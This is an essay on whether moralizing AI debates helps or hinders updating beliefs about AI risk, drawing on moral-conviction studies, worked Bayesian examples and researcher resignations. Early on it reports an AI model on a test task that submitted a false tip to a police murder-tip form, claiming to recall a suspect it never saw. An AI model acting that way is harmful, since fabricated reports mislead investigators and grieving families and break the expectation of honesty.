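# Does moralizing debates about AI impede or sharpen factual updating about AI risk?

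## What moralizing and updating mean

People disagree about factual questions on artificial intelligence, such as how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm, and about moral ones, such as whether the companies building them are behaving badly and whether anyone should be building them. Moralizing an issue means treating it as a question of right and wrong, not only of taste, convenience or cost. Updating means changing how probable one thinks a factual claim is in response to new evidence. Psychologists have studied moralized attitudes since at least the 1990s, on subjects such as smoking, eating meat, abortion and gun control. Research applying the same tools to AI is newer and much scarcer, and very little of it directly concerns AI risk.

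An incident from 2026 shows how the two kinds of argument mix. On the night of July 18, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips on unsolved murders. The model was performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages and had no information about any murder, but it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

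Suppose two people read that report. Ruth has no settled opinion of AI companies, while Omar already thinks it is wrong to build systems like this one. Both now have the same facts, but it is not obvious whether they should end up with the same beliefs, or what it would show about Omar if they didn't.

### Claims, judgments and stances

In an argument, Ruth and Omar would probably mix factual claims, moral judgments and policy stances. A factual claim is about how likely a harm is, such as the chance that AI agents under test will injure somebody outside the company in the next few years. A moral judgment is about who is doing wrong, and a policy stance is about what should be done. The police department combined all three in a few lines of its statement, where it gave the dates, called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", and said the company must strengthen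 its safeguards.

A person can hold almost any combination of views about risk, blame and rules. Someone may think the chance of serious injury is tiny and still blame Anthropic for practising on a website meant for grieving families. Someone else may think the danger is large, blame nobody in particular, and oppose new rules because they expect the rules to fail.

Moral judgments depend on facts, though, and small factual differences can change them a good deal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. According to the dates Anthropic gave the police, it found the tip on September 28, about ten weeks after the model sent it, and notified the department nine days later, on October 7. Withholding a known incident for two months would look like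 concealment, but if these dates are right, most of the delay came from poor monitoring. A reader who learns this might reasonably change the accusation without becoming any less worried about AI agents.

The factual claim must also be specific, because "AI risk" covers a very wide range. It includes harms that people have already reported. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such reports, includes the exposure of more than 100,000 chatbot conversations through share links that search engines had indexed, and chatbots that allegedly endorsed suicide as an option to users who were venting about their mental health. The term also covers existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. One piece of evidence can matter a lot for one kind of risk and hardly at all for another. The Philadelphia tip is some evidence of how well a company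 supervises its test agents but much weaker evidence about extinction, so a reader who changes their mind about the company's supervision but not about extinction has not ignored anything.

### Moral conviction, moralization and moral framing

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines moral conviction as the belief that one's attitude on an issue reflects one's core sense of fundamental right and wrong. The paper distinguishes this from preference, which is a matter of taste, and convention, which is what one's group or the authorities require. For example, driving on the left breaks a convention in the United States, but Americans don't generally consider it immoral for the British to do it.

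Skitka and colleagues let respondents judge whether an issue is moral, whereas earlier researchers had often decided this themselves, counting abortion and gay marriage, for instance, but not the Iraq war. In a typical survey, they name an issue and ask how much a person's feelings about it are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions" and how much they are "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong". Respondents answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", and researchers average the answers. *Moral and religious convictions*, which pooled many such studies, used between one and four items of this sort. A question about AI might be to what extent your position on letting AI agents use public websites reflects your core moral beliefs and convictions.

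That question doesn't measure which side a person is on, so someone who believes that slowing AI down is wrong, because it would delay new medicines, can score as high as Omar. It also doesn't measure how likely a person thinks disaster is, so someone can answer "very much" and think disaster unlikely.

Researchers also distinguish moral conviction from other ways of holding an opinion strongly. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (2025) asked respondents separately whether they cared a lot about a position and whether they were certain about it. This matters for updating because a very certain person may be hard to move on any topic, moral or not, so a study that measured only certainty could not show whether certainty or moral conviction was responsible. Skitka and colleagues report that measures of attitude strength sometimes relate to other variables in the opposite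 direction from moral conviction.

People tend to experience their moral convictions as objectively true, which helps explain why claims and judgments get mixed together. Across 21 issues in three studies, the strength of a person's moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with how far they saw their position as objective fact. So Omar may feel that "building this is wrong" has the same standing as "the model sent a false tip", and he may take a challenge to either as a challenge to both. The correlation comes from political issues in general, and it still allows for many people who hold a moral conviction without regarding it as a fact.

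Moral conviction is also more than having a moral opinion. People often make moral judgments about matters they don't feel strongly about, and they can hold those judgments loosely. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people who was at fault in everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. Some of them then saw how Reddit users had split on the same dispute, with no arguments attached. In this group, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning the person switched verdict or lost confidence, against 5.3% in a control group. Skitka and colleagues, by contrast, review experiments in which people with strong moral convictions held out against majority opinion. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured people's confidence and did not ask about conviction. Ruth will have a view if asked whether Anthropic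 was at fault, but she may change it after the next thing she reads.

Moralization is the process by which someone comes to see an issue as a matter of right and wrong, or comes to see it more strongly that way. Measuring this change properly requires questioning the same people at least twice. *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, a Dutch study about Zwarte Piet, the blackface character in the country's Saint Nicholas festivities, asked participants the conviction questions before and after they encountered other people's statements about him, and counted the increase as moralization. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that most people who oppose AI hold moral convictions about it. A single survey can show that many people hold such convictions, but not how they came to hold them.

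Skitka and colleagues propose that how a person comes to moralize an issue depends on how they already see it. Someone who sees it as pure preference must first recognise that it could be a moral matter, which takes some thought and usually some argument about harm. For someone who already partly sees it as moral, a vivid, upsetting image can be enough. The researchers offer this as a model for others to test. If it is right, the same shocking story about AI could moralize the issue for one reader but not for another.

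A speaker frames a subject by picking out some of its aspects and making them more prominent, as *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations* explains, and a moral frame emphasizes what is right or wrong about the subject. The United Nations used a moral frame when it called slowing global warming a "moral imperative". *Should governments moralize health?* (2025) distinguishes messages that call a behaviour morally good, which tend to invite admiration or gratitude, from messages that call it morally bad, which tend to invite anger or disgust. In the AI case, "companies that report their own failures are doing right by the public" is a moral frame that praises, and "companies that test on strangers are reckless" is one that blames.

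The speaker's frame and the listener's conviction can vary independently. Omar keeps his conviction when he reads a dry technical bulletin, and a fiery speech may not change Ruth's. Still, *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) found that moral messages tended to raise readers' conviction in experiments on crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Skitka and colleagues describe studies in which researchers repeatedly showed people videos of animal suffering in meat production. Many came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue, but some reacted against the message and saw it as less of one.

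Moral framing often adds factual content. "The model lied to the police" sounds harsher than "the model submitted a false tip", and it also implies that the model intended to deceive. If a reader's estimate of AI risk changes after reading the first sentence, the cause may be the blame or the added factual claim.

### Updating

Updating follows an exact rule. Suppose Ruth starts out giving a 10% probability to the claim that, within five years, an AI agent under test will seriously harm someone outside the company running it. How far the Philadelphia report should move her depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say she judges that ratio to be 3.

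Suppose 1,000 possible worlds fit what Ruth knew before she read the report, and the claim is true in 100 of them and false in 900. Suppose also that a report like this one appears in 60% of the worlds where the claim is true and 20% of those where it is false, which is a ratio of 3. The report then appears in 60 worlds where the claim is true and 180 where it is false. Ruth has read the report, so she must be in one of those 240 worlds, and 60 out of 240 is 25%. The calculation is quicker in odds, because 1 to 9 multiplied by 3 is 3 to 9.

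Lena, a second reader, also starts at 10% but considers the evidence weaker and gives it a ratio of 1.5. Tom, a third reader, agrees with Ruth about the evidence but starts at 1%. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Reader | Starting probability | Ratio given to each report | After one report | After four independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 3 | 25% | 90% |
| Lena | 10% | 1.5 | 14% | 36% |
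| Tom | 1% | 3 | 3% | 45% |

After one report, Tom and Ruth both multiplied their odds by 3, so her odds are still eleven times his. This is parallel updating, in which people who start from different views move in the same direction, by similar amounts, on the same evidence. Whether the amounts look similar depends on the scale. In percentage points, Tom moved two and Ruth moved fifteen, and the gap between them grew from 9 points to 22. A survey that counts percentage points will therefore make Tom seem closed-minded and the two of them seem to be drifting apart, even though Tom has done nothing wrong. Lasting disagreement is weak evidence of bias because it can come entirely from different starting points.

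The last column shows the effect of real discounting. By the fourth report, Tom has overtaken Lena, though he began far below her. A low starting point matters less as evidence accumulates, while a habit of discounting every report reduces each update. The comparison assumes that the four reports are independent. The stories from ABC News and The Straits Times describe one event, so a reader who counted them as two would update twice on the same evidence.

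Even Lena may not be biased. She might reason that Anthropic itself disclosed the tip, and that a careful company that searches its own records and publishes what it finds will produce reports like this whether or not AI is dangerous. That is a decent argument for a lower ratio. But if she would have given full weight to an equally solid report that supported her view, she is showing what psychologists call biased assimilation, which means rating evidence as stronger when it supports what one already thinks. Detecting it requires comparing how someone treats welcome and unwelcome evidence, so a single estimate from one reader is not enough.

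The table does not yet include Omar. Suppose he starts at 10% and gives the report a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises his estimate to 25%, the same as Ruth's. He still opposes building these systems as strongly as before, so from outside he seems not to have reacted. But his objection is that companies have no right to try out their agents on people who never agreed to it. That objection does not depend on the probability of injury, so he had no reason to change his stance when his estimate rose.

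Stances can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to morality. If a precaution costs one unit and would prevent a harm worth a thousand, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that harm is above 0.1%. It is therefore worth taking at 1%, 10% or 25%, so Tom, Lena and Ruth could all support it on cost-benefit grounds both before and after the report. Someone who tells a pollster that nothing would change their position on AI is describing their stance, and the pollster has to ask separately what they think will happen.

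One view is that moralizing impedes updating because people who see an issue as right against wrong discount or avoid evidence against their side. The opposing view is that moralizing sharpens updating because people who think something important is at stake pay closer attention and work harder to get the facts right. A third view is that moral language mostly changes commitment, meaning what people will do, demand or refuse, and leaves their probability estimates roughly unchanged.

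## The case that moralizing impedes updating

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction, published an early form of this argument in a short 2007 essay, *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. He argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers. Once they know which side they are on, they feel obliged to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, and conceding a point to the other side feels like treachery. One of his examples was a puzzle that AI researchers used to illustrate a difficulty in automated reasoning: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans aren't, and Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist? Yudkowsky thought the puzzle would annoy Republican readers and distract people from the logic.

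He advised people only to avoid political examples when their point was about something else, and he still thought politics worth reasoning about carefully. The essay is also about taking sides, which people can do without any moral conviction. It bears on moralizing because people who see an issue as right against wrong often see their opponents as wrongdoers, and it is harder to grant a point to a wrongdoer than to someone with different tastes.

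Michael Inzlicht, a University of Toronto psychologist who co-wrote *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks people should "moralize as little as possible", and that when they do moralize, their judgments should respond to evidence about consequences. He mainly criticizes deontological objections to AI, which rest on rules about the act itself, whatever its results. Someone who thinks AI art is wrong regardless of its benefits has no reason to reconsider when shown evidence of those benefits. Inzlicht accepts that people need some deontological rules, but he thinks such rules easily lead people astray. He points out that many people have condemned homosexuality with the same refusal to consider consequences.

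Inzlicht describes a typical exchange with a colleague who refuses to use AI. She says it uses too much water, and he sends her an article disputing that. She then says the models make things up, and he replies that their accuracy has improved dramatically. She then says that the struggle of doing the work yourself is the whole point. Inzlicht concludes that she is rationalizing a gut feeling. He may be right, but the conversation would have gone the same way if the struggle had been her main reason and the other two were secondary. She may even have changed her mind about the water, and he may have missed it because she still refused to use AI. Asking her a month later how much water AI uses would help settle whether she did.

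Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, the first author of the moralization paper, worries more about the consequences of the refusal. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), she argues that persuading those critics to stay, listen and make themselves heard is harder than getting AI's champions to build responsibly. Critics who leave miss evidence that might correct them, and developers no longer hear their objections. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she grants that a deontological objection to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what researchers know about AI and about how people moralize things. Unlike Inzlicht, she doesn't want people to stop moralizing AI. She wants critics to be engaged and accurate, because companies can easily dismiss criticism that is factually wrong.

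Her comparison between critics and champions goes beyond her data, since surveys of the public don't measure how hard it is to make a company behave responsibly. The complaint about accuracy is older than her essays. In 2023, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore* accused AI ethicists of sticking to outdated criticisms of AI systems and avoiding polite dialogue with people they disagreed with. These are all observers' impressions of other people. Turning them into evidence requires an explanation of how moral convictions could affect factual beliefs, and psychologists have proposed several.

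### Trade-offs people refuse to consider

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react to what he called taboo trade-offs, which exchange a sacred value, such as a life, for an ordinary one, such as money. In an experiment he published with colleagues in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for a small boy's liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Readers condemned an administrator who chose the other needs, and they thought less of one who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between two children's lives, they thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time.

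In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came close to declaring it taboo to weigh the benefits of slowing AI against the harms. He wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". The factual claim may well be true, since some patients would die waiting for a medicine that arrives a year late. But calling those deaths murder makes the claim hard to discuss. If a year's delay for safety testing is murder, then asking how much safer that year would make AI seems like bargaining over lives. People on the other side do the same when they say that nobody may gamble with humanity at any odds.

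As an invented example, suppose a one-year delay would cost a million lives. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who thinks it would lower that chance by one percentage point should support the delay, and someone who thinks it would lower it by one in a million should oppose it. Evidence could help settle their disagreement. Andreessen would probably say that the real reduction is close to zero, but someone who rules out the comparison never gets to the point of estimating the reduction.

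But people can refuse the comparison without holding any false belief. Even Tetlock's result that seems closest to a factual error is about decisions. People setting insurance premiums were willing to charge more in neighbourhoods with more fires, but when they learned that those neighbourhoods were mostly Black, many refused to use the fire rates. They could still have believed the rates were accurate. Moralizing probably affects belief indirectly, because someone who has decided never to use a number has little reason to look it up or notice when it changes.

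Such refusals can also be less absolute than they sound. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes an experiment that asked people whether they would sacrifice one man to save a hundred. Liberals tended to refuse when the man was Black and the hundred played in the New York Philharmonic, saying that killing is never justified. They were significantly more willing when the man was White and the hundred played in the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Conservatives treated the two cases more evenly, but in a related study they forgave civilian deaths more readily when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did. So someone who tells a pollster that no benefit would change their mind about AI may be more flexible when they care about the benefit.

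### Facts that fit the verdict

Another proposed mechanism acts on beliefs directly. People like their attitudes and beliefs to be consistent, so a judgment about how things ought to be can influence a belief about how they are. Ringel and colleagues call this moral coherence. For example, people who think the death penalty is wrong in itself also tend to believe that it doesn't deter murder, even though their objection doesn't depend on whether it does.

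Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto documented this pattern for several practices in 2013 and found it was stronger among people with more moral conviction. The pattern alone is weak evidence that moral judgments shape factual beliefs, because people might have based their judgments on the facts. So Liu and Ditto gave participants essays arguing that capital punishment is right or wrong in itself, with no information about its costs or benefits. The essays still changed what readers believed about how well the death penalty deters crime and how often it kills innocent people.

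Omar's objection to the Philadelphia test didn't depend on the probability of injury either, so there was no reason for his estimate to differ from Ruth's. Moral coherence predicts that he would still come to think injuries more likely than she does, because he thinks the testing is wrong.

The research closest to this situation is about parents. In *No Child Left Alone* (2016), Ashley Thomas, Kyle Stanford and Barbara Sarnecka report six studies of how moral judgments affect estimates of danger. Participants read about a child whose mother was away for less than an hour. In one of the five stories, a 10-month-old slept for 15 minutes in a cool car in a gym's underground garage. In another, an 8-year-old read a book for 45 minutes in a coffee shop a block from home. The researchers varied only the reason for the mother's absence. Either a car had hit her and briefly knocked her unconscious,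 or she had left by choice, to work, volunteer for a charity, relax or meet a lover. Participants then rated the danger to the child from 1 to 10.

In a study of 1,328 people described in UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016), the average rating of the danger to a child left alone was 6.99, and the most common was 10. People saw less danger when an accident had kept the mother away than when she had chosen to leave, and the most when she was meeting a lover. Sarnecka argues that people had the order backwards, because a mother who plans to be away can leave a phone or go over the safety rules.

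Participants may have used the danger scale to express disapproval without really thinking the child was less safe. To test this, the researchers asked some participants directly whether the mother had done something wrong, expecting that giving disapproval another outlet would lower the danger ratings. Instead, disapproval influenced the ratings more strongly, and the ratings closely followed how wrong people thought the mother had been. When the researchers replaced the mothers with fathers but kept the children and the number of minutes the same, participants treated absence for work more like an accident.

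A stronger objection is that a mother's reason for leaving is some evidence about her. A reader might suppose that a mother who leaves to meet a lover is careless in other ways, and it would then be sensible to estimate a somewhat higher risk to her child. This could explain part of the gap between the estimates for a mother meeting a lover and a mother at a charity event, but not why the estimates were higher for the mother at the charity event than for one lying unconscious in the road.

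A later study left less room for that explanation. O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, asked 841 Americans to judge infection risks. In one story, Joe gets stuck in an elevator for 25 minutes with five strangers. In one version he is going to restore power for an elderly neighbour whose air conditioning has failed in dangerous heat, and in another he is going to buy cocaine. The strangers are equally infectious in both versions. Participants still judged morally good errands safer than bad ones, and unintended exposures safer than intended ones. An errand's importance made little difference once the researchers controlled for its morality. The effects were small, but Relihan told Science News that they could still matter because people repeatedly encounter such stories on social media.

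Experts may also let moral judgments affect their risk estimates. In July 2020 the Texas Medical Association published a chart of COVID-19 risks that rated a trip to the beach as riskier than sitting in a doctor's waiting room, although researchers already had good evidence that outdoor spaces were safer. O'Connor and colleagues suspect that the chart's makers were partly rating whether people ought to go. That is a guess about their reasoning, but that kind of mistake is familiar, and a safety researcher rating the danger of AI projects could make it too.

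An AI version of the experiment would describe one test of an AI agent on public websites and vary only the company's reason for running it, such as finding patients for a cancer trial or selling online gambling. If moral coherence works here as it does for parents and viruses, people would think the gambling test was more likely to hurt someone. The bias could also lower risk estimates, since readers who agree with Andreessen that building AI quickly saves lives would have the same motive to think AI is safe that Omar has to think it is dangerous.

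All these studies compare what people believe under different descriptions. None measures how far people move when given new evidence, so they are better evidence about starting points than about updating. Suppose disapproval has raised Omar's starting estimate of the risk to 25% while Ruth's is 10%, and four independent pieces of good news arrive, each three times more probable if the agents are safe. If both weigh the news correctly, Ruth ends at about 0.1% and Omar at about 0.4%, which is close enough for most purposes. If Omar discounts the news, treating each piece as only 1.25 times more probable if the agents are safe, he ends at 12%. As with Tom and Lena, discounting the evidence leaves a much larger gap than starting from a different estimate. Thomas and colleagues' results are compatible with disapproval either raising people's starting estimates or making them discount evidence.

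### Bias that people notice and approve of

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people often realize that moral feelings are shaping their beliefs and see nothing wrong with it, so pointing it out may not be enough. In their first two studies, 122 and 225 American adults considered factual claims, such as that God exists or that genetically modified foods are safe to eat. For each claim, participants said whether they believed it, how confident they were, which way their evidence pointed, and whether believing it would make them a better friend or more useful to society.

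Evidence had the largest effect on belief. Participants believed a claim about 90% of the time when they thought their evidence favoured it, and about 17% of the time when they thought it didn't. For the fifth of beliefs with the highest moral value, though, the 17% rose to 43%. Typical examples were that animals suffer as humans do and that police are biased against minorities. Participants generally felt justified in believing without favourable evidence, with an average rating of 4.92 on a seven-point scale. The effect was specific to moral value. Once the researchers had accounted for it, thinking that a belief would make life easier or make the person more popular had no further effect.

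A further experiment used two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants, both from the 1990s and nearly identical in method. One found that ethnic minorities tipped less than White customers, and the other found no difference. Each participant read about one of them. Participants were more sceptical of the morally unwelcome result, and they recognized that moral considerations had influenced them, but they still rated their own reasoning as good.

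This is probably the most worrying evidence for AI debates, because it is about factual belief and because the usual remedy assumes that people want to be impartial. Someone may feel that judging an AI system harmless would be disloyal to the people it has hurt, and an enthusiast may feel that dwelling on disaster is disloyal to patients waiting for a cure. They may not be bothered to hear that these feelings are affecting their estimates.

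Still, none of the claims in those first two studies was about AI risk, and evidence is unlikely to settle several of them soon, such as whether people have free will. A forecast that an AI agent will seriously injure someone within five years will turn out right or wrong, which leaves less room for believing whatever seems decent. The researchers also define bias broadly, to include demanding more evidence before accepting a belief that would do harm if it were false, and they take no position on whether people should do this. A higher standard is sensible before repeating a generalization about race or announcing that a product is safe, but that is a rule about what to say and do, and people can follow it while keeping an honest private estimate.

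### Distrust and the price of changing one's mind

Moral conviction can also change how people see those who present evidence. Ringel and colleagues describe a "personal" kind of moralization, in which people shift from arguing about the issue to arguing about their opponents' motives. In the American immigration debate, for instance, the right accuses the left of encouraging illegal immigration to gain voters, and the left accuses the right of racism. They cite earlier work in which people who felt highly involved in an issue were more likely to attribute selfish and biased motives to those who disagreed.

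People who doubt AI risk often argue this way about those who warn of it. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, begins its explanation of extinction warnings with the incentives some AI scientists and developers have to create fear. *No sacred cows*, a column in The Spectator Australia, calls the warnings an "elite boondoggle" that lets technology founders and failed politicians reinvent themselves as public intellectuals, and gives this as the main reason to be sceptical. AI's critics are just as suspicious of AI companies, which profit when the public feels reassured.

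Much of this suspicion is sound. If a company would call its agent safe in 90% of the worlds where it is safe and in 60% of those where it isn't, its announcement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. The same goes for a professor who would warn of disaster whether or not one was likely. But this distrust applies to people's word and has little bearing on an experiment that others have repeated. It also can't justify updating in the opposite direction. If warnings would come whether or not AI is dangerous, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and hearing them should leave a person's estimate of the risk about where it was. The columnist's argument is a reason to ignore the warners but not a reason to think AI safe, and it is a mistake to become less worried every time an interested party sounds worried.

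Distrust can therefore impede updating, because it changes the likelihood ratio that people give to each piece of evidence. The AI examples include no measurements, though. Two opinion pieces show that people reason from motives, but not that moral conviction makes them do it more.

Moralizing can also make it socially risky to change one's mind in public. Ringel and colleagues report that people who moralize more political issues feel warmer towards their own side and more hostile towards the other, and that people with moral attitudes are less willing to mix with those who disagree. Someone in such a group who says that the water figures were wrong, or that the extinction argument has a gap, may look like the traitor Yudkowsky describes. An employee of an AI company whose colleagues all think that delay costs lives faces the same difficulty when the evidence suggests danger.

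This pressure first affects what people say. People can change their minds and keep quiet about it, but their silence can mislead others. Suppose ten friends tell Ruth that AI agents are bound to hurt somebody, and she treats the statements as independent and gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her estimate rises from 10% to about 87%. If her friends would have said the same whatever they privately thought, their statements were not evidence and she should have stayed at 10%. Other people's moral convictions have made her estimate badly wrong, even though she has none herself and weighs what she hears in good faith. When critics leave the wider conversation, as Oldemburgo de Mello fears, people in Ruth's position will find it harder to discover such errors.

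People concede a fact more easily if they can keep their stance. In Persuasion's *My Intelligence Isn't Artificial, Thanks*, a writer describes deciding to boycott AI, partly on moral grounds and partly because they suspected it was a "one-trick pony". The writer now accepts that recent models are vastly better, but is "more adamant" about the boycott than ever.

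## The case that moralizing sharpens updating

People who refuse to use AI on moral grounds can still follow the subject closely, as the boycotter in Persuasion evidently does. Oldemburgo de Mello compares this to politics, where some of the most ideologically extreme people also know the most and are more likely to correct the other side's misinformation on social media. Inzlicht wants people to moralize as little as possible, while Oldemburgo de Mello asks how to make good use of the moralizing they already do.

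Moral concern could plausibly make people better informed. Estimating AI risk carefully takes many hours, and one citizen's estimate has almost no effect on what happens, so most people sensibly spend their time on something else. Someone who thinks lives are at stake, or that a company is wronging people, has a reason to read AI incident reports anyway.

But the people in her parallel mostly correct the other side's errors. Suppose twenty claims about AI are circulating, ten alarming and ten reassuring. Four of each are false, and Omar starts out believing them all. He checks the reassuring ones, because they annoy him, and finds the four that are false. He is now wrong about four claims instead of eight, but his picture is more lopsided, because he believes ten alarming claims and six reassuring ones when six of each are true. An AI enthusiast who checked only the alarming claims would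 find the other four errors. Each would benefit from the other's work only if they were still talking, and Oldemburgo de Mello fears that the fiercest critics have stopped.

Moral language can also draw other people's attention. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. His post on X passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's May 2024 post, which accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's February 2026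 post, which warned that the world was in peril, drew about a million in its first 48 hours.

All three men used strong language, so the language can't explain much of the difference. Lichtenberg suggests the difference was mostly due to timing, because American opinion had turned against data centres in the spring of 2026 and people were ready to hear bad news about AI. The newsletter Interconnects likewise describes Coxon as stumbling into a "powder keg".

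A large audience isn't evidence either. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Somebody who saw Coxon's post forty times still had one statement from one person. Some of his readers presumably learned about AI incidents they had never heard of, but view counts can't show how many.

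### What a calm voice implies

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that people who hide their alarm mislead their listeners. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he writes that humans are very good at picking up social cues. Listeners tend to treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He also suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for a sign that it would be badly received. If so, their silence keeps them from learning how receptive others are.

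Suppose Ruth hears an AI researcher discuss extinction in a calm, technical voice. She assumes there is a 30% chance a researcher would sound this calm if the danger were serious, and a 90% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then one third, so her estimate that the danger is serious falls from 10% to under 4%. But if professional habit makes researchers sound calm 90% of the time whether or not the danger is serious, their tone isn't evidence either way, and she should have stayed at 10%. In that case she updated correctly from a wrong assumption about how researchers talk.

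Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers phrase things for the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he is right, the public has been reassured by a tone adopted for the press.

But the same reasoning applies to people who would sound alarmed whatever the news. Soares wants people to say what they believe, which helps only if unworried people do so too. His advice to treat the threat as obvious is harder to defend. One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed but thought it a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious when it isn't to the audience. Another liked Soares's good examples because they left the listener free to disagree. A listener who feels pressed to agree may say they agree without updating.

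Soares's argument also supports candour more than it supports moral framing. The most informative reply to Coxon's post came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate gives Ruth more information than Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives", without blaming anyone. Even a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so a person could honestly use Coxon's phrase whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 50%.

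Soares is describing what he has seen in conversations, not an experiment. Whether urgent messages change people's minds is something researchers can test.

### A duty to believe on evidence

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The man doubts that the ship is safe but persuades himself that it is, reasoning that it has survived many voyages, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought the man was guilty of those deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, and concluded that it is always wrong, for anyone,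 "to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

This is a moral demand about how to reason, and it doesn't favour any answer about the ship. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, describes having been in a position much like the shipowner's. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophic risks, if they were real, were remote, and that others would find fixes in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer tell himself this, and he couldn't bear to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance.

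By his account, moral concern ended his motivated reasoning. But he is recalling how he reached a conclusion he now thinks is correct, and people rarely remember reaching such conclusions by replacing one bias with another. Love of their work could make researchers underestimate the risk, but fear for their grandchildren could also make them overestimate it.

Clifford's rule also needs adapting. The evidence is insufficient to be sure either that AI will cause extinction or that it won't. A reader who applied the rule only to the warnings would end up as comfortable as the shipowner. The rule works better as a duty to assign each claim the probability the evidence supports, even when that probability is awkwardly in the middle.

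Some people do feel such a duty. In 2016, Tomas Ståhl, Maarten Zaal and Linda Skitka reported eight studies of an attitude they called "moralized rationality". Their questionnaire measures how far people agree that, for example, it is immoral to hold on to a belief when there is substantial evidence against it. The answers were stable over time and distinct from how much people valued being rational themselves. People who scored high were less likely to hold common beliefs that science doesn't support. They were also more inclined to want people punished for reasoning badly, and more willing to help a charity that fights irrational beliefs.

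None of these studies was about AI, and the link with unsupported beliefs is a correlation. Someone who already rejects astrology gives up nothing by calling belief in it immoral. The harder test is whether people who score high give up a belief they care about, and their wish to punish other people's bad reasoning doesn't show that they do. Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants let moral considerations influence their beliefs and felt justified in doing so, which suggests that Clifford's rule competes with other moral motives and that people often follow those instead.

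Still, one person can hold both kinds of conviction. Omar may think it wrong to test agents on strangers and also wrong to fool himself. When four pieces of good news about AI agents arrive, the first conviction gives him a motive to discount them, and the second gives him a motive to check whether he is doing that. A campaign that praised its members for publicly correcting their own side's mistakes would be using moral pressure as Clifford did.

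### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid moral judgments, because they must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a machine isn't stamping out defective belt buckles. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

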